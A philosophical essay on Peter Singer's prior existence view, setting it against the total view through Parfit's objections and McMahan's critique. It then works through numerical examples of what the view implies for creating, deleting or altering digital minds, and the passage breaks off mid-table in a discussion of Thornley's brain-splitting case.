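# Singer's prior existence view and the ethics of creating digital minds

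## The rule that only independently existing beings count

Whether to create a very large number of digital minds is a question in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who will exist. A digital mind is a computer system capable of subjective experience. A being is sentient if it can have experiences that feel good or bad to it. Nobody has settled whether a computer system could be sentient, but for this argument we need only suppose that some could. If a company could run a billion digital minds, and almost all of them would enjoy their existence, would their welfare give the company a reason to create them? If their lives would be wretched instead, would that give it a reason not to?

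Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher who wrote *Animal Liberation* (1975), distinguished two rules about whose welfare counts. Both are forms of utilitarianism, the doctrine that we should bring about the greatest balance of good over bad in the lives of sentient beings. On the total view, we should maximise the sum of welfare, including that of beings who exist only because of our choice. On the prior existence view, we should count only the welfare of beings who already exist or who will exist whatever we decide. Singer's examples were children and farm animals, but neither rule depends on what a being is made of.

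### The two sums

Suppose we must choose between two options, A and B. Let P(A) be the set of all beings who would ever exist if we chose A, and P(B) the set who would ever exist if we chose B. Let w(i, A) be the welfare of being i over its life under option A, on a scale where zero marks a life neither good nor bad for the one who lives it. On the total view, the value of option A is

Total(A) = Σ w(i, A), adding over every i in P(A).

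On the prior existence view it is

Prior(A) = Σ w(i, A), adding over every i in both P(A) and P(B).

The value of B works the same way, and on each view the better option is the one with the higher value. The only difference lies in who is on the list. A being who appears in both sets is an independent being, and a being who appears in just one is a contingent being. (Visak (2011), in *Killing happy animals*, a dissertation on the two views, writes "necessary" for "independent".)

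For example, a couple deciding whether to have a child might expect the child to be happy but expect to be slightly worse off themselves, because they would lose sleep and money.

| | No child | Child |
|---|---|---|
| First partner | 50 | 48 |
| Second partner | 50 | 48 |
| Child | does not exist | 60 |
| Sum on the total view | 100 | 156 |
| Sum on the prior existence view | 100 | 96 |

On the total view, the couple should have the child, by a margin of 56. On the prior existence view they should not, by a margin of 4, because only the two partners exist under both options. The rule is not biased against children as such, since both views would favour having the child if parenthood raised each partner's welfare by 2. But the prior existence view does not count the child's own happiness as a reason to have it, or the child's misery as a reason not to. If the child's welfare were −60 instead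 of 60, the prior existence sum would still be 96, which is a serious problem for the view.

The phrase "whatever we now decide" becomes ambiguous when there are three or more options, as the British philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out in 1976. In *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, he described a woman who plans to conceive in a few months and can have a treatment now that would spare her future child a disability. The treatment would not change which child she has, so if we compare treatment with no treatment, the same child exists either way and counts. But the woman could also remain childless. If an independent being must exist under every option open to her, the child does not count, and neither does the harm of refusing the treatment. This is a strong reason to apply the rule to options in pairs, as the formulas above do.

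Despite its name, the prior existence view also covers beings who do not exist yet, so long as they will exist whatever we now decide. Singer (2011) says this in a parenthesis in *Taking Life*, a chapter from the third edition of his textbook *Practical Ethics*. Suppose a town council is voting on a fence around a flooded quarry. A girl who will be born next spring whether or not the fence is built is an independent being, and her risk of drowning counts for as much as anyone's. The philosopher Jeff McMahan (2025), in *Are Animals – and Persons – Morally "Replaceable"?*, calls the term "prior existence" misleading because the act may affect the interests of such people even though they do not exist before it.

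### Stephen's pig and the receptacles

Singer needed the distinction because of an old defence of eating meat. In 1896 the essayist Leslie Stephen wrote that "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon," since farmers would breed no pigs if nobody ate pork. Meat eaters take one pig's life, but their demand also brings another pig into existence, and on Stephen's reasoning the benefit to the second pig makes up for the loss to the first. Singer named this the replaceability argument and noted that food writers such as Michael Pollan have revived it. Replaceability is the claim that creating a being can make up for painlessly killing another that was equally happy.

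Suppose a pig on a decent farm has 10 units of welfare ahead of it. The farmer can let it live, or kill it painlessly and replace it with a new pig that would not otherwise exist and would also have 10 units. On the total view, the options tie at 10 units each, so any pleasure someone takes in the bacon makes killing the better option. On the prior existence view, the new pig is a contingent being whose welfare doesn't count, so letting the first pig live yields 10 units and replacing it yields zero. A utilitarian who holds the total view must therefore agree with Stephen in principle, but one who holds the prior existence view need not. McMahan concludes more generally that no sentient being is replaceable on the prior existence view, because the good of a new life is never in itself a reason to start it.

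This does not amount to a ban on killing. The diners exist under both options, so their pleasure counts, and if it came to more than 10 units it would outweigh the pig's loss even without a replacement. The philosopher John Martin Fischer (1983) raised a similar difficulty about Singer's discussion of chickens. He imagined a gourmand who savours one bird in many dishes over several days, and wondered why that pleasure should not compensate for the chicken's lost pleasure. Any utilitarian who weighs pleasures against each other faces this question, whichever beings they count.

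Whether a being counts also depends on when the decision is made. Before the farmer breeds a pig, that pig is contingent, and the pleasant life it would have is no reason to breed it. Once the pig is in the pen, it exists and has a full claim to be counted. Stephen's defence treats the two decisions as one by weighing the slaughter against the farmer's credit for giving the pig life, but the prior existence view gives the farmer no such credit.

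Singer explained why the total view leads to replaceability by comparing sentient beings to receptacles for something valuable, such as pleasure. If one receptacle breaks, no harm is done as long as its contents can be poured into another without spilling. Critics of utilitarianism have often repeated this image, but Singer warned against taking it too seriously. Pleasure, unlike a liquid in a jar, cannot exist apart from a conscious being who feels it, so even on the total view sentient beings are not merely receptacles. The warning is fair, but the total view still counts the same amount of pleasure equally, no matter whose life it occurs in.

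Singer also thought the argument a poor defence of most actual meat eating, because it cannot cover factory farms, where the animals' lives seem to be more of a burden than a benefit to them. And if creating happy life is good, then presumably the planet should hold as many happy beings as it can, which might mean replacing most humans with a much larger number of small contented animals. The argument's defenders also cannot confine it to animals, since some humans have no greater mental abilities than a pig or a chicken. Singer imagined clones who never develop mentally beyond infancy, and who live happily until surgeons painlessly kill them for their organs. A modern Stephen could say that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for organs than the clone. These cases make replaceability uncomfortable but, as Singer acknowledged, do not refute it. They also leave open which rule about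 whose welfare counts is right.

### Narveson, the 1976 paper and the 1979 book

Singer believed that Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, was the first to notice that utilitarianism could take either form. The direct forerunner of the prior existence view is Jan Narveson. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), Narveson answered the stock objection that utilitarians must want as many children as possible, so long as the children's happiness would exceed their misery. He replied that the classical principle requires everyone to be as happy as possible, which means that *if* a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible, and that this implies nothing about whether to add people.

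Narveson imagines a country called Fervia, whose king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians will soon rise because a city of extremely happy Martians is joining the kingdom. The average does rise, but only because the word "Fervians" now covers the Martians too. No Fervian who heard the announcement is any happier. Narveson thought that a couple make the same mistake if they count their future child's happiness as an increase in the general happiness, since the child did not exist before and so has not become happier. He concluded that, apart from its effects on other people, having a happy child is a matter of taste. He compared this to promising, where we have a duty to keep the promises we make but no duty to make as many as we can.

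Parfit read Narveson's argument as requiring only that the people we benefit or injure would exist whether or not we performed the act. This is more generous than reading it as a concern for present people only, and it is very nearly the prior existence view. Unlike that view, however, Narveson held that a couple who could foresee a miserable child would have a duty not to have it. He reasoned that we break a duty to people only if there is somebody to whom we have failed in it. Parents who knowingly have a miserable child have failed that child, but parents who decline to have a happy child have failed nobody. This position is an early form of the procreation asymmetry, the claim that there is reason not to create miserable beings but no reason to create happy ones for their own sake. The prior existence view has no such asymmetry built into it, because its sum leaves out contingent beings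 whether they would be happy or miserable.

Singer first defended a rule of this type in "A Utilitarian Population Principle" (1976). He had rejected the total view because it seemed to favour an ever larger population with an ever lower quality of life. His alternative was looser than the rule in the formulas above. Because different population policies lead to the birth of different people, he took "those who will exist anyway" to mean a number of lives rather than particular individuals. On this rule, if every feasible policy would leave at least ten million people in the next generation, we should judge each policy by how well off its happiest ten million would be. Parfit's reply in the same volume persuaded Singer to give up this proposal.

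The rule had its present name, the prior existence view, by the time of *Practical Ethics* (1979). Parfit had written of "person-affecting" principles, but Singer changed the term because the view does not refer specifically to persons rather than other sentient creatures. Singer uses "person" for a self-conscious being, one aware of itself as existing over time, so a rule about persons might leave out chickens and newborn infants. McMahan avoids the word for much the same reason and writes "individual-affecting". "Person-affecting views" has since become the usual label for the family of views, including the prior existence view, that hold that an outcome is better or worse only because it is better or worse for particular beings.

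The 1979 book presented the prior existence view and the total view as two versions of utilitarianism, and tentatively suggested using both. Persson (1995), in *Peter Singer on why persons are irreplaceable*, quotes Singer's later description of this idea as applying the total view to sentient beings who are not self-conscious and the prior existence view to those who are. Fischer's review illustrates this with birds. If chickens are not self-conscious, it might be permissible to kill one that has lived well, provided that another takes its place. Shooting a wild duck is wrong, because no new duck comes into existence as a result and the world loses a pleasant life. No replacement would make killing a self-conscious being good.

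Singer's main reason for letting self-consciousness settle which sum applies was that a self-conscious being can want to go on living. In *Utilitarian Problems*, a review of the 1979 book in Reason, Eric Mack objected that, on utilitarian terms, a new person whose desire to live is fulfilled makes up completely for the death of an existing one. Singer had also said that self-conscious individuals lead lives of their own. Mack found that far more plausible but thought it had no place in a utilitarian theory.

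Mack had found a real gap, because a being's ability to want to go on living affects how much it loses by dying but does not settle whether contingent beings belong in the sum. McMahan similarly argues that, for utilitarianism in general, whether persons are replaceable depends on the choice between impersonal and individual-affecting reasons, whatever one takes welfare to be. Applied literally, the combined rule also oddly gives us a reason to create happy chickens for the sake of their happiness, but no such reason to create happy people. Singer dropped the proposal in the second edition, published in 1993.

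## Parfit's objection and Singer's later positions

The prior existence view deals poorly with choices that change who will exist but not how many people will. Parfit raised this objection against Narveson and Singer in 1976, calling it the "Identity Objection". Philosophers now call it the non-identity problem, the difficulty of saying what is wrong with a choice that creates worse-off beings who would otherwise never have existed.

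### Two women and an energy policy

In the 2011 edition of *Practical Ethics*, Singer retells Parfit's story of two women, here called Ruth and Jane. Ruth is three months pregnant, and her doctor has found a defect in the fetus that would make her child's life considerably worse, though still worth living. A pill with no side effects would cure it, but Ruth does not take it. Jane is not pregnant yet. She has a temporary condition that would give the same defect to any child she conceives in the next three months, and no pill can help. If she waits three months, her child will be healthy, but she does not wait. Most of us would say that both women have done wrong, and equally wrong if waiting is no harder than taking a pill.

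Ruth's child can complain that she would have been better off if her mother had taken the pill, but Jane's child has no such complaint, because if Jane had waited, a different egg and sperm would have produced a different child. Parfit argued that this holds on both of the main theories of identity. Some philosophers think that a person could only have come from the egg and sperm she did come from. Others think she could have come from different cells, so long as the child was similar enough to her. But two children conceived months apart are as unlike as ordinary siblings, so they are different people on the second theory too.

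Suppose a life with the defect is worth 40 and a life without it is worth 60. Ruth's child exists whether or not Ruth takes the pill, so on the prior existence view taking it is better by 20. Neither of Jane's possible children exists under both options, so the view counts neither of them. It counts only Jane and the other people who exist either way, and if waiting would be even a slight nuisance to them, it implies that Jane should not wait. A disabled child might make life harder for Jane's family, which would count in favour of waiting, but Parfit warned against relying on such side effects because they can also count against it.

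They do point the other way when a whole society makes the choice. Parfit compared a Short Term Policy, which slightly raises the quality of life for about three generations and then lowers it badly, with a Long Term Policy that avoids the collapse. Singer turned these into a choice about climate change. Under "Business As Usual" we keep burning the cheapest fuel, and under "Sustainability" we quickly stop using fossil fuels and live a little less well. With made-up numbers, the two sums look like this.

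| | Business As Usual | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people who exist under both policies | 52 each | 50 each |
| 1,000 later people, Business As Usual only | 20 each | do not exist |
| 1,000 later people, Sustainability only | do not exist | 60 each |
| Sum on the total view | 25,200 | 65,000 |
| Sum on the prior existence view | 5,200 | 5,000 |

An energy policy affects where people work and how much they travel, and therefore who meets whom and when they conceive. Parfit remarked that even a fuel crisis alters the timing of many conceptions. After a few generations, nobody alive under one policy would have existed under the other, so none of these people count on the prior existence view. That leaves the 100 people at the top of the table, each of whom is 2 units better off under Business As Usual. Lowering the 20 in the second row to 1, or even to −20, would not change the prior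 existence sums.

Singer imagines leaving a document for the people of the twenty-third century, explaining that Sustainability would not have made them better off, because they would never have existed. If their lives are worth living, this answers any personal complaint they could make, yet Business As Usual still seems clearly wrong. Singer concluded that we can condemn it only by comparing the people who will live with the different people who might have lived instead, and the prior existence view does not allow that comparison. The view gives the welfare of these later people no weight at all, which goes further than giving the distant future less weight than the present or recognizing special duties to our own children, positions that someone might defend.

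In his 1976 paper, Singer had already struggled with the case of a child so diseased that it would be better off dead. He could not count the child's misery as a reason against conceiving it, so he appealed to the effects on other people. He argued that the parents would later be obliged to kill the child for its own sake, and that infanticide tends to affect others badly. Parfit replied that a hospital might keep the child alive, and that doctors might learn something useful from the case. The effects on others would then be slightly good, and the child's predictable misery would still not count as a reason against conceiving it.

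### The best-off P people

Jane's child would be worse off born now than born later in the same sense that children are taller now than they were a hundred years ago, although no particular child has grown as a result. We could let "her child" mean whichever child Jane has, and tell her to do the best for "her child". Parfit thought this was a cheat, although it gives the right answer. If Jane refuses to wait, the reworded principle implies that she has affected her child for the worse, which is not true of the child she actually has. The principle also gives no clear guidance when the options contain different numbers of people.

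Singer repaired his view with the 1976 rule, which counts a number of lives instead of particular people. Let P (a number, not a set as in the earlier formulas) be how many people will exist whichever of two policies we adopt. The better policy is the one whose best-off P people are better off on average. In the energy example, P is 1,100 and the averages are about 23 under Business As Usual and 59 under Sustainability, so the rule favors Sustainability, as most of us want.

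Parfit then showed that the repaired rule can rank three options in a circle. He imagined a society without injustice where luck still makes half the people better off than the rest, and where the average quality of life falls as the population grows. He drew the options as blocks, but numbers make the problem easier to check. In A, there are 100 people with an average welfare of 10. In B, there are 100 people at 11 and 100 at 5. In C, there are 200 people at 9 and 200 at 3.

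| Comparison | P | Average of the best-off P people | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 100 | A: 10, B: 11 | B |
| B with C | 200 | B: 8, C: 9 | C |
| C with A | 100 | C: 9, A: 10 | A |

Only the best-off 100 people in B count when we compare it with A, but all 200 count when we compare it with C, which lowers B's average to 8. So B is better than A, C is better than B, and A is better than C, which means that whichever we choose, we should have chosen another.

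Singer had noticed that his rule could produce circles like this, and he considered accepting them because each comparison takes different lives into account. Parfit agreed that this caused the circles but did not think it made them acceptable. Singer also hoped that the problem would not arise in practice, but that is hard to maintain because Parfit's example requires only a crowded society where luck plays some part.

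The 1976 paper also contained a stricter rule, which Parfit separated from the one above. Under this rule, P is the smallest number of people who could exist under any available policy, and it stays the same for every comparison. With P fixed at 100, B comes first, A second and C last, so the ranking is no longer circular. But suppose we act on this ranking and move to B. Singer assumed that even the strictest feasible policy would only keep a population stable, so the next generation will contain at least 200 people. P is now 200, and C is better than B. Each later generation should then move to a still larger population with a lower quality of life. Singer had rejected the total view because it seemed to lead to a similar result.

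He considered keeping P at its original value for the rest of history, but rejected the idea because most people would then be second-class citizens whose welfare hardly mattered. He also considered forbidding the move to B because of where it leads. Parfit saw no reason to forbid that move rather than the next one, since the rule recommends both. Letting populations shrink does not help unless the strictest feasible policy is for nobody to have children. The smallest possible future population is then zero, so there is nobody left to compare.

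The original rule, about particular individuals, has a related fault. In Parfit's example, the woman could have the treatment for her future child, refuse it, or remain childless. If her own welfare is the same in all three cases, having the treatment is better than refusing it, because the same child exists either way. But the child does not count when we compare either option with childlessness, so both options tie with childlessness. Two options that tie with a third should also tie with each other, but these do not. Parfit's solution was to say that an act is worse *if* it affects someone for the worse, without adding "and only if". The prior existence view cannot adopt that solution as long as it treats options with equal sums as equally good.

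### Hart's challenge and the debit model

In 1979, Singer proposed applying the prior existence view to self-conscious beings and the total view to the rest. He explained why he dropped this proposal in the preface to the 1993 edition, which Persson quotes. He had come to think that preference utilitarianism, which says we should satisfy preferences as far as possible, distinguished sharply enough between the two groups on its own, since killing thwarts a desire to go on living only in a being that has one. A single version of preference utilitarianism could therefore cover every sentient being.

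In his review of the first edition, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had raised much the same objection as Mack. If the preferences of other people can outweigh someone's desire to live, Hart asked, "why cannot they be outweighed by new preferences created to take their place?" If they can, persons are as replaceable as pigs, and it makes no difference whether we count preferences or pleasures.

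Singer replied that satisfying a preference someone already has is very different from creating a new preference and then satisfying it. If you are thirsty, you have a reason to drink, but you have no reason to make yourself thirsty just because there is plenty of water. He proposed treating an unsatisfied preference as a debit in a moral ledger. Satisfying the preference only cancels the debit.

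Suppose a woman's desire to go on living has a weight of 10. Killing her leaves a permanent debit of 10. A replacement who also wants to live starts with a debit of 10, which a full life cancels, so the killing and the replacement together come to −10. Hart counts the replacement's satisfied desire as +10, so his total is zero.

The debit model also seemed to solve several of the earlier problems. A miserable child has many preferences that nobody can satisfy, so creating it is wrong, while creating a happy child is neutral. This is the procreation asymmetry that Narveson had defended on other grounds. Ruth and Jane act equally wrongly because each creates a child with a larger remaining debit than the child she could have had. Business As Usual is wrong for the same reason. Unlike the prior existence view, the model allows comparisons between different possible people, because a debit counts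 regardless of whose it is.

However, the argument about thirst is weaker than it looks. Singer admitted that we sometimes welcome a new desire, as when we walk before a good dinner to work up an appetite. He said that whether we welcome one depends on whether the whole experience would be desirable in terms of our other preferences. Persson found this hard to reconcile with the ledger and thought it sounded more like classical utilitarianism, in which pleasure is what counts.

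### The Peopled Universe

On the debit model, even the best life leaves a small debit, because nobody satisfies every desire. This implies that it would have been better if none of us had been born. Singer regarded this as the one serious objection to the model, and in the 2011 edition he tested it by comparing two universes. The Nonsentient Universe never contains any sentient life. The Peopled Universe contains several billion self-aware beings who enjoy love, friendship and meaningful work, and whose literature and music are as good as Shakespeare's and Mozart's, but who are mortal and have some unsatisfied desires. The debit model values the Nonsentient Universe at zero and the Peopled Universe below zero, so it implies that the Nonsentient Universe is better.

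It seemed obvious to Singer that the Peopled Universe is better, and that even a universe containing only happy sheep would be better than an empty one. He acknowledged that he had little to offer anyone who disagreed. A determined preference utilitarian could say that the Peopled Universe and the empty one are equally good, and that we resist this only because evolution gave us an instinct to reproduce.

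Singer's solution was to add a second kind of value that does not depend on anyone's preferences. Pleasure might be the only thing with this value, or love, knowledge and the appreciation of beauty might also have it. Lives we could create can then be good even though nobody wants them beforehand. This allowed Singer to abandon the prior existence view, which he now called "clearly not adequate" for some of these questions. He relied on the debit model to avoid the conclusion that persons are replaceable. He conceded that he could not say how to trade the two kinds of value against each other.

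In *Comments on*, a reply to readers of the chapter, Singer (2011) made a further concession. The philosopher Leslie Francis had objected that a utilitarian must allow large enough credits to outweigh a debit, and Singer agreed. He claimed only that a replacement with an *equally* good life would not make up for killing someone, which left open whether a replacement with a much better life might. In the ledger, though, a new person's preferences come to zero at best, so any credit from the replacement must come from value that doesn't depend on preferences. Whether persons are protected from being killed and replaced therefore depends on the exchange rate between that value and preferences, which Singer could not supply.

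### McMahan's dilemma

McMahan argued in December 2025 that this gap creates a dilemma. Suppose that a child's life would contain 100 units of joy and other preference-independent goods, and a debit of 5 from frustrated desires. If preferences take absolute priority, no amount of joy can make up for the frustrated desires, so having this or any other child is wrong. If joy can make up for them, having the child may be permissible, but joy can then also make up for a frustrated desire to go on living.

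For example, if 10 units of joy offset one unit of debit, the child's life has a balance of 50, because it contains 100 units of joy and a debit worth 50. Killing the woman whose desire to live has a weight of 10 creates a debit worth 100 units of joy, so two such children would make up for her death and three would more than make up for it. More children would be needed if we also counted the joy she loses, or if each unit of debit took more joy to offset. But as long as a new life still has a positive balance, some number of new lives will be enough. With this approach, Singer can avoid either condemning all procreation or making persons replaceable, but not both.

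McMahan also thought the debit model was wrong about desire. He borrowed a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams between conditional desires, which matter only if we are going to be alive anyway, and categorical desires, which give us a reason to stay alive. Thirst is usually conditional, but wanting to finish a novel or see a child grow up may be categorical. We begin life with no desires. If acquiring a desire only put us in debt, and satisfying it only brought us back to zero, preferences could never make a life good for the person living it.

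McMahan also objected to Singer's use of Ruth and Jane to support replaceability. Jane will have one child whether or not she waits, whereas killing a being and replacing it brings an additional being into existence. Suppose we could either save a 20-year-old, who would then live to 80, or create a new person who would live to 60. Each option adds 60 years of good life, but it is hard to believe we have equally strong reasons for both, and Parfit never claimed we do. I think this is McMahan's most useful point for judging the prior existence view.

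The non-identity problem counts heavily against the prior existence view, but it does not establish the total view's implication that we have reason to create additional happy beings.

McMahan proposed a better mixture for utilitarians. It applies the prior existence view to preferences, counting their satisfaction as a positive good only for beings who exist or will exist regardless of the choice, and adds weaker impersonal reasons to create good lives. This avoids condemning procreation, but creating enough happy beings could still justify killing someone. McMahan's own solution, which a utilitarian cannot accept, is a moral constraint against killing persons even when killing would produce more good.

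### From preferences to happiness

By then Singer had abandoned preference utilitarianism. In *The Point of View of the Universe*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2014) defended hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that pleasure is the only ultimate good and pain the only ultimate evil. They also suggested that even someone who finds the prior existence view more plausible should give possible future beings some weight, such as 10 per cent. In *Twenty Questions*, an interview for the Journal of Practical Ethics, Singer said that Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek's criticisms had finally persuaded him to give up preference utilitarianism. He accepted that the distinction between persons and other sentient beings no longer mattered directly. It could still matter indirectly, because beings who know that others like them are being killed will fear for their own lives.

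That leaves persons with less protection than the debit model was meant to give them. On a hedonistic total view, nothing of value is lost if someone dies painlessly and in secret and an equally happy person takes their place. McMahan's general point about replaceability implies that this result comes from the total view, not from the shift from preferences to pleasure.

Singer looked back on the 1976 paper in an interview, *Peter Singer on being provocative, EA, how his moral views have changed* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2019). He called Parfit's criticism "devastating" and said that he had more or less dropped his proposal because he could not answer it. He had been uncertain about population ethics ever since. He was somewhat sympathetic to the total view because it is coherent and consistent, and he was inclined to think we might have to accept what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion,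 that a huge population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller population of very happy people. He had also said in *Twenty Questions* that he leaned towards the total view without being sure of it.

Singer later leaned the same way, with the same hesitation. In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Peter Singer on Utilitarianism, Influence, and Controversial Ideas* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether human extinction would be less of a tragedy if intelligent aliens lived somewhere beyond our reach. Singer answered that the same amount of happiness would be lost. Yet in *Animal Liberation Now* (2023), the revision of his 1975 book, he wrote that he was still in doubt about whether it is good to bring happy beings into existence.

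Singer replied briefly to McMahan in *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)* (2025). He wrote that McMahan "ably indicates the difficulties" of combining the two kinds of value, and that his own doubts about preference utilitarianism had begun around the time the 2011 edition was due at the publisher. He did not attempt a detailed defence, and invited younger philosophers who sympathise with his work to answer his critics.

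## What the rule implies for creating digital minds

Singer has largely treated conscious machines as a new case of the problem of how we treat animals. In a 2009 newspaper column, he and Agata Sagan asked whether we would take the feelings of conscious robots into account, and found little in how we have treated animals to suggest that we would. The comparison with farming is close. A pig on a factory farm and a digital mind in a data centre would both exist because somebody had a use for them, and their owners might profit from ignoring how they felt.

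Singer holds that any sentient being is entitled to equal consideration of its interests, so a firm that built a sentient digital system would have to weigh that system's interests like anyone else's once it existed. The firm could avoid this duty by not making the system conscious, if it could tell whether a system was conscious. Neither point settles whether creating a happy digital mind would be good, or whether creating a miserable one would be wrong. Singer does not appear to have applied the prior existence view to AI, so the implications below are inferences from the rule.

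*Sentience and Beyond* (Ghose, Häyry and Singer, 2025) describes how Sankalpa Ghose built a chatbot called Peter Singer AI by giving a language model access to Singer's writings and interview transcripts, along with instructions about his character. When Matti Häyry asked it about sentient AI, it produced the answer that such a system would warrant moral consideration similar to that of other sentient beings. Singer authorised the interview, but a language model generated the chatbot's answers, so they are not a substitute for his opinion.

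### A million minds

Suppose a firm can create a million digital minds whose work would bring existing people 1,000 units of welfare. In one version, each mind's life is worth +1 to that mind, and in the other it is worth −1.

| | Happy minds | Miserable minds |
|---|---|---|
| Existing people | +1,000 | +1,000 |
| The million minds | +1,000,000 | −1,000,000 |
| Prior existence sum for creating them | +1,000 | +1,000 |

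Not creating the minds scores zero, so on the prior existence view the firm should create them in both cases. Whether the minds would be happy or miserable doesn't count for or against creating them. If each miserable life were worth −1,000 instead of −1, the bottom row would stay the same.

The rule even implies that cancelling the miserable project would be wrong, because existing people would lose 1,000 units and the misery prevented wouldn't count as a gain. The philosopher Elliott Thornley describes a similar case in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*. A woman called Nikita makes people who will exist anyway slightly worse off, and so prevents the creation of a huge number of people with awful lives. If those lives don't count, Nikita acts wrongly, although what she does seems right.

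Once the firm switches the minds on, they exist whether it keeps them running or deletes them, so they count in full. Keeping the miserable minds running would now do them a million units of harm for a benefit of 1,000, so the firm should delete them, even though it was right to create them a moment earlier. It should keep the happy minds running unless that would harm others by more than a million units. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, similarly observe that the complications of person-affecting principles "drop away" once such beings exist.

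A firm that looks ahead will include these later duties in its decision, and they can count against creating even happy minds. Suppose the electricity and hardware needed to keep the happy million running will leave existing people 5,000 units worse off. Once the minds exist, the firm should keep them running anyway. If it foresees this, the total for creating them is 1,000 minus 5,000, which is below zero, so it should not create them. Shulman and Bostrom consider a much larger version of this problem, in which digital minds turn resources into welfare so efficiently that a simple utilitarian would have to give them everything. A person-affecting principle could then give us a duty not to create them. Miserable minds don't create this burden, since the firm can meet its duty to them by deleting them.

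Whether the firm can profit from creating miserable minds depends on when the benefit arrives. If the 1,000 units build up slowly over the minds' lives, deleting the minds gives up the benefit, and a firm that foresees this has no reason to start. But if the benefit arrives within an hour, before anyone can intervene, the firm can create the minds, collect the benefit and delete them.

The suffering in that hour never counts in any decision, because the minds are contingent beings before the firm creates them, and by the time they count, the hour is in the past. The firm could launch a new batch every hour for a year without making any decision that is wrong under the rule. Judging the whole year as one policy would not change this, because every mind in it would still be contingent. An hour may also be a long time for a digital mind. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run at least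 thousands of times faster than humans, and at a thousand times our speed, a mind would live through about six weeks in that hour.

### The miserable child and cheap deletion

Singer knew that the rule had this implication for children. In *Practical Ethics* (2011), he asked why a possible child's pain should count against having the child if its pleasure does not count in favour. His best answer, which he admitted was "not very good," was that conceiving a miserable child is not directly wrong, but that we should end the child's life once it exists. He called this paradoxical at best, because it means parents do nothing wrong by conceiving a child they know they will be obliged to kill.

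The indirect objection in Singer's 1976 paper depends on the burden that ending a life places on other people, which might be close to nothing for software. An infant's death can leave a grieving family, but deleting a digital mind may take one command, which the firm can automate, and perhaps nobody outside the firm knew that the mind existed.

Even if deletion did upset the staff, and this meant a loss of 200 units, a firm that had already gained 1,000 would still be 800 ahead. It could reduce the loss by hiring people who didn't mind. The staff's distress also need not grow with the number of minds deleted, so the indirect objection could be just as weak for a billion of them. Little is left of the objection, and it concerns the staff's feelings when it should concern those of the digital minds.

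The reply still fails if deletion is made harder. Singer pointed out that where euthanasia is a crime, parents may have overriding reasons not to kill a miserable child, who might then suffer for decades. On the prior existence view, they would still have done nothing wrong in conceiving the child. A firm could be in the same position if legislators banned deleting digital minds, perhaps to protect them. The misery of a million minds might justify breaking such a law, but the firm may be unable to delete them if it has sold them to customers who keep them running.

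A firm might be able to cure a miserable mind instead of deleting it. Changing the rest of its life from −1 to +1 would be a gain of 2 for a being who already exists, while deletion would be a gain of only 1, so the rule favours the cure. But a drastic cure might not preserve the same mind. McMahan argues that new desires improve a person's life only if the change preserves a high degree of psychological continuity, since otherwise it undermines the person's reason to care about that future. If the firm rewrote nearly all of a mind's memories and desires, it would arguably have deleted one being and created another. The happiness that followed would belong to a contingent being, so under the rule the rewrite would be no better than deletion.

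### "Whichever", "whatever" and "we"

So far the firm has had two options at a time. With more than two, the ambiguity that Parfit found in the rule matters again, because the rule could count beings that will exist "whichever" of two things we do, or only those that will exist "whatever" we do. Suppose a lab could build a mind to a rough design, build it to a gentle but expensive one, or leave it unbuilt. The designs differ only in how strongly the mind feels frustration, so we will assume that the same mind would exist under both. (If they produced different minds, this would be another case of the non-identity problem.)

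| | Unbuilt | Rough | Gentle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing people | 0 | 10 | −5 |
| The mind | does not exist | 40 | 60 |

Suppose a being counts only if it will exist whatever the lab does. The mind then doesn't count, because the lab could choose not to build it. The lab should therefore choose the rough design, which is better for existing people by 15. This would be true even if the rough design made the mind's life worth −1,000.

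If the mind counts whenever it would exist under both options being compared, it counts when we compare the two designs, and gentle is better than rough by 55 to 50. But it doesn't count when we compare either design with leaving it unbuilt. Rough is then better than unbuilt by 10 to 0, and unbuilt is better than gentle by 0 to −5. So gentle is better than rough, rough is better than unbuilt, and unbuilt is better than gentle. Singer's rule about the best-off people ranked populations in a circle, and the original rule about particular beings also produces a circular ranking here, with a single mind.

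Thornley notes that philosophers who count only those who exist in both of two outcomes usually add another rule for cases with three or more options. The prior existence view needs one too. Reading "whichever" as "whatever" avoids the circle only by ignoring what the rough design does to the mind, and that seems a worse fault.

The word "we" is also a problem, because whether a mind will exist regardless of a decision depends on who is deciding. Suppose the minds in the million-mind project will be miserable, and an engineer cannot stop the project because the firm would replace her if she refused to work on it. She can, however, change a setting to make each life less bad without changing which minds exist. Under the rule, she must weigh their suffering in full, since they will exist whatever she decides. The board, which could cancel the project, may ignore the same suffering when it decides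 whether to go ahead. If the engineers could stop the project by all resigning, the minds would be independent beings for each engineer but contingent beings for the engineers as a group.

This gives the strongest duties to the people with the least power. A defender could reply that the rule is about reasons for particular choices, and that people with different options have different reasons. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the suffering should be irrelevant for someone who could prevent it altogether.

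If a rival would build a million minds in the firm's place, the board is in the engineer's position only if they would be the *same* minds. Suppose the firm's minds would be happy, at +1 each, while the rival's would be different minds with miserable lives, at −1 each. No mind exists in both outcomes, so none of them counts under the rule. The firm has no reason, for the minds' sake, to build its happy minds in place of the rival's miserable ones. If existing people would benefit slightly more from the rival's product, the firm should let the rival go ahead.

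### Copies and the division of Anna

A rival that stole the firm's files might run exact copies of the firm's digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy of a mind would be a new person or another instance of the original. Shiller (2026) faces a related difficulty in counting AI individuals in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, because people can transmit, clone or fork them, and one model on one cluster of chips might supply conversations for a hundred virtual friends. Whether a copy is a new person matters a great deal to the prior existence view, because a new being would be contingent and the continuation of an existing one would not.

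Thornley's argument about dividing a person is directly relevant here. Thornley imagines that surgeons can split Anna's brain and put each half into a replica of her body. The two resulting people, Lefty and Righty, would both have her memories and character, and her stream of consciousness would continue in both. Thornley compares leaving Anna whole with three ways of splitting her.

| | No Split | Split A | Split B | Split C |
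|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna before any split | 80 | 70 | 10 | 10 |
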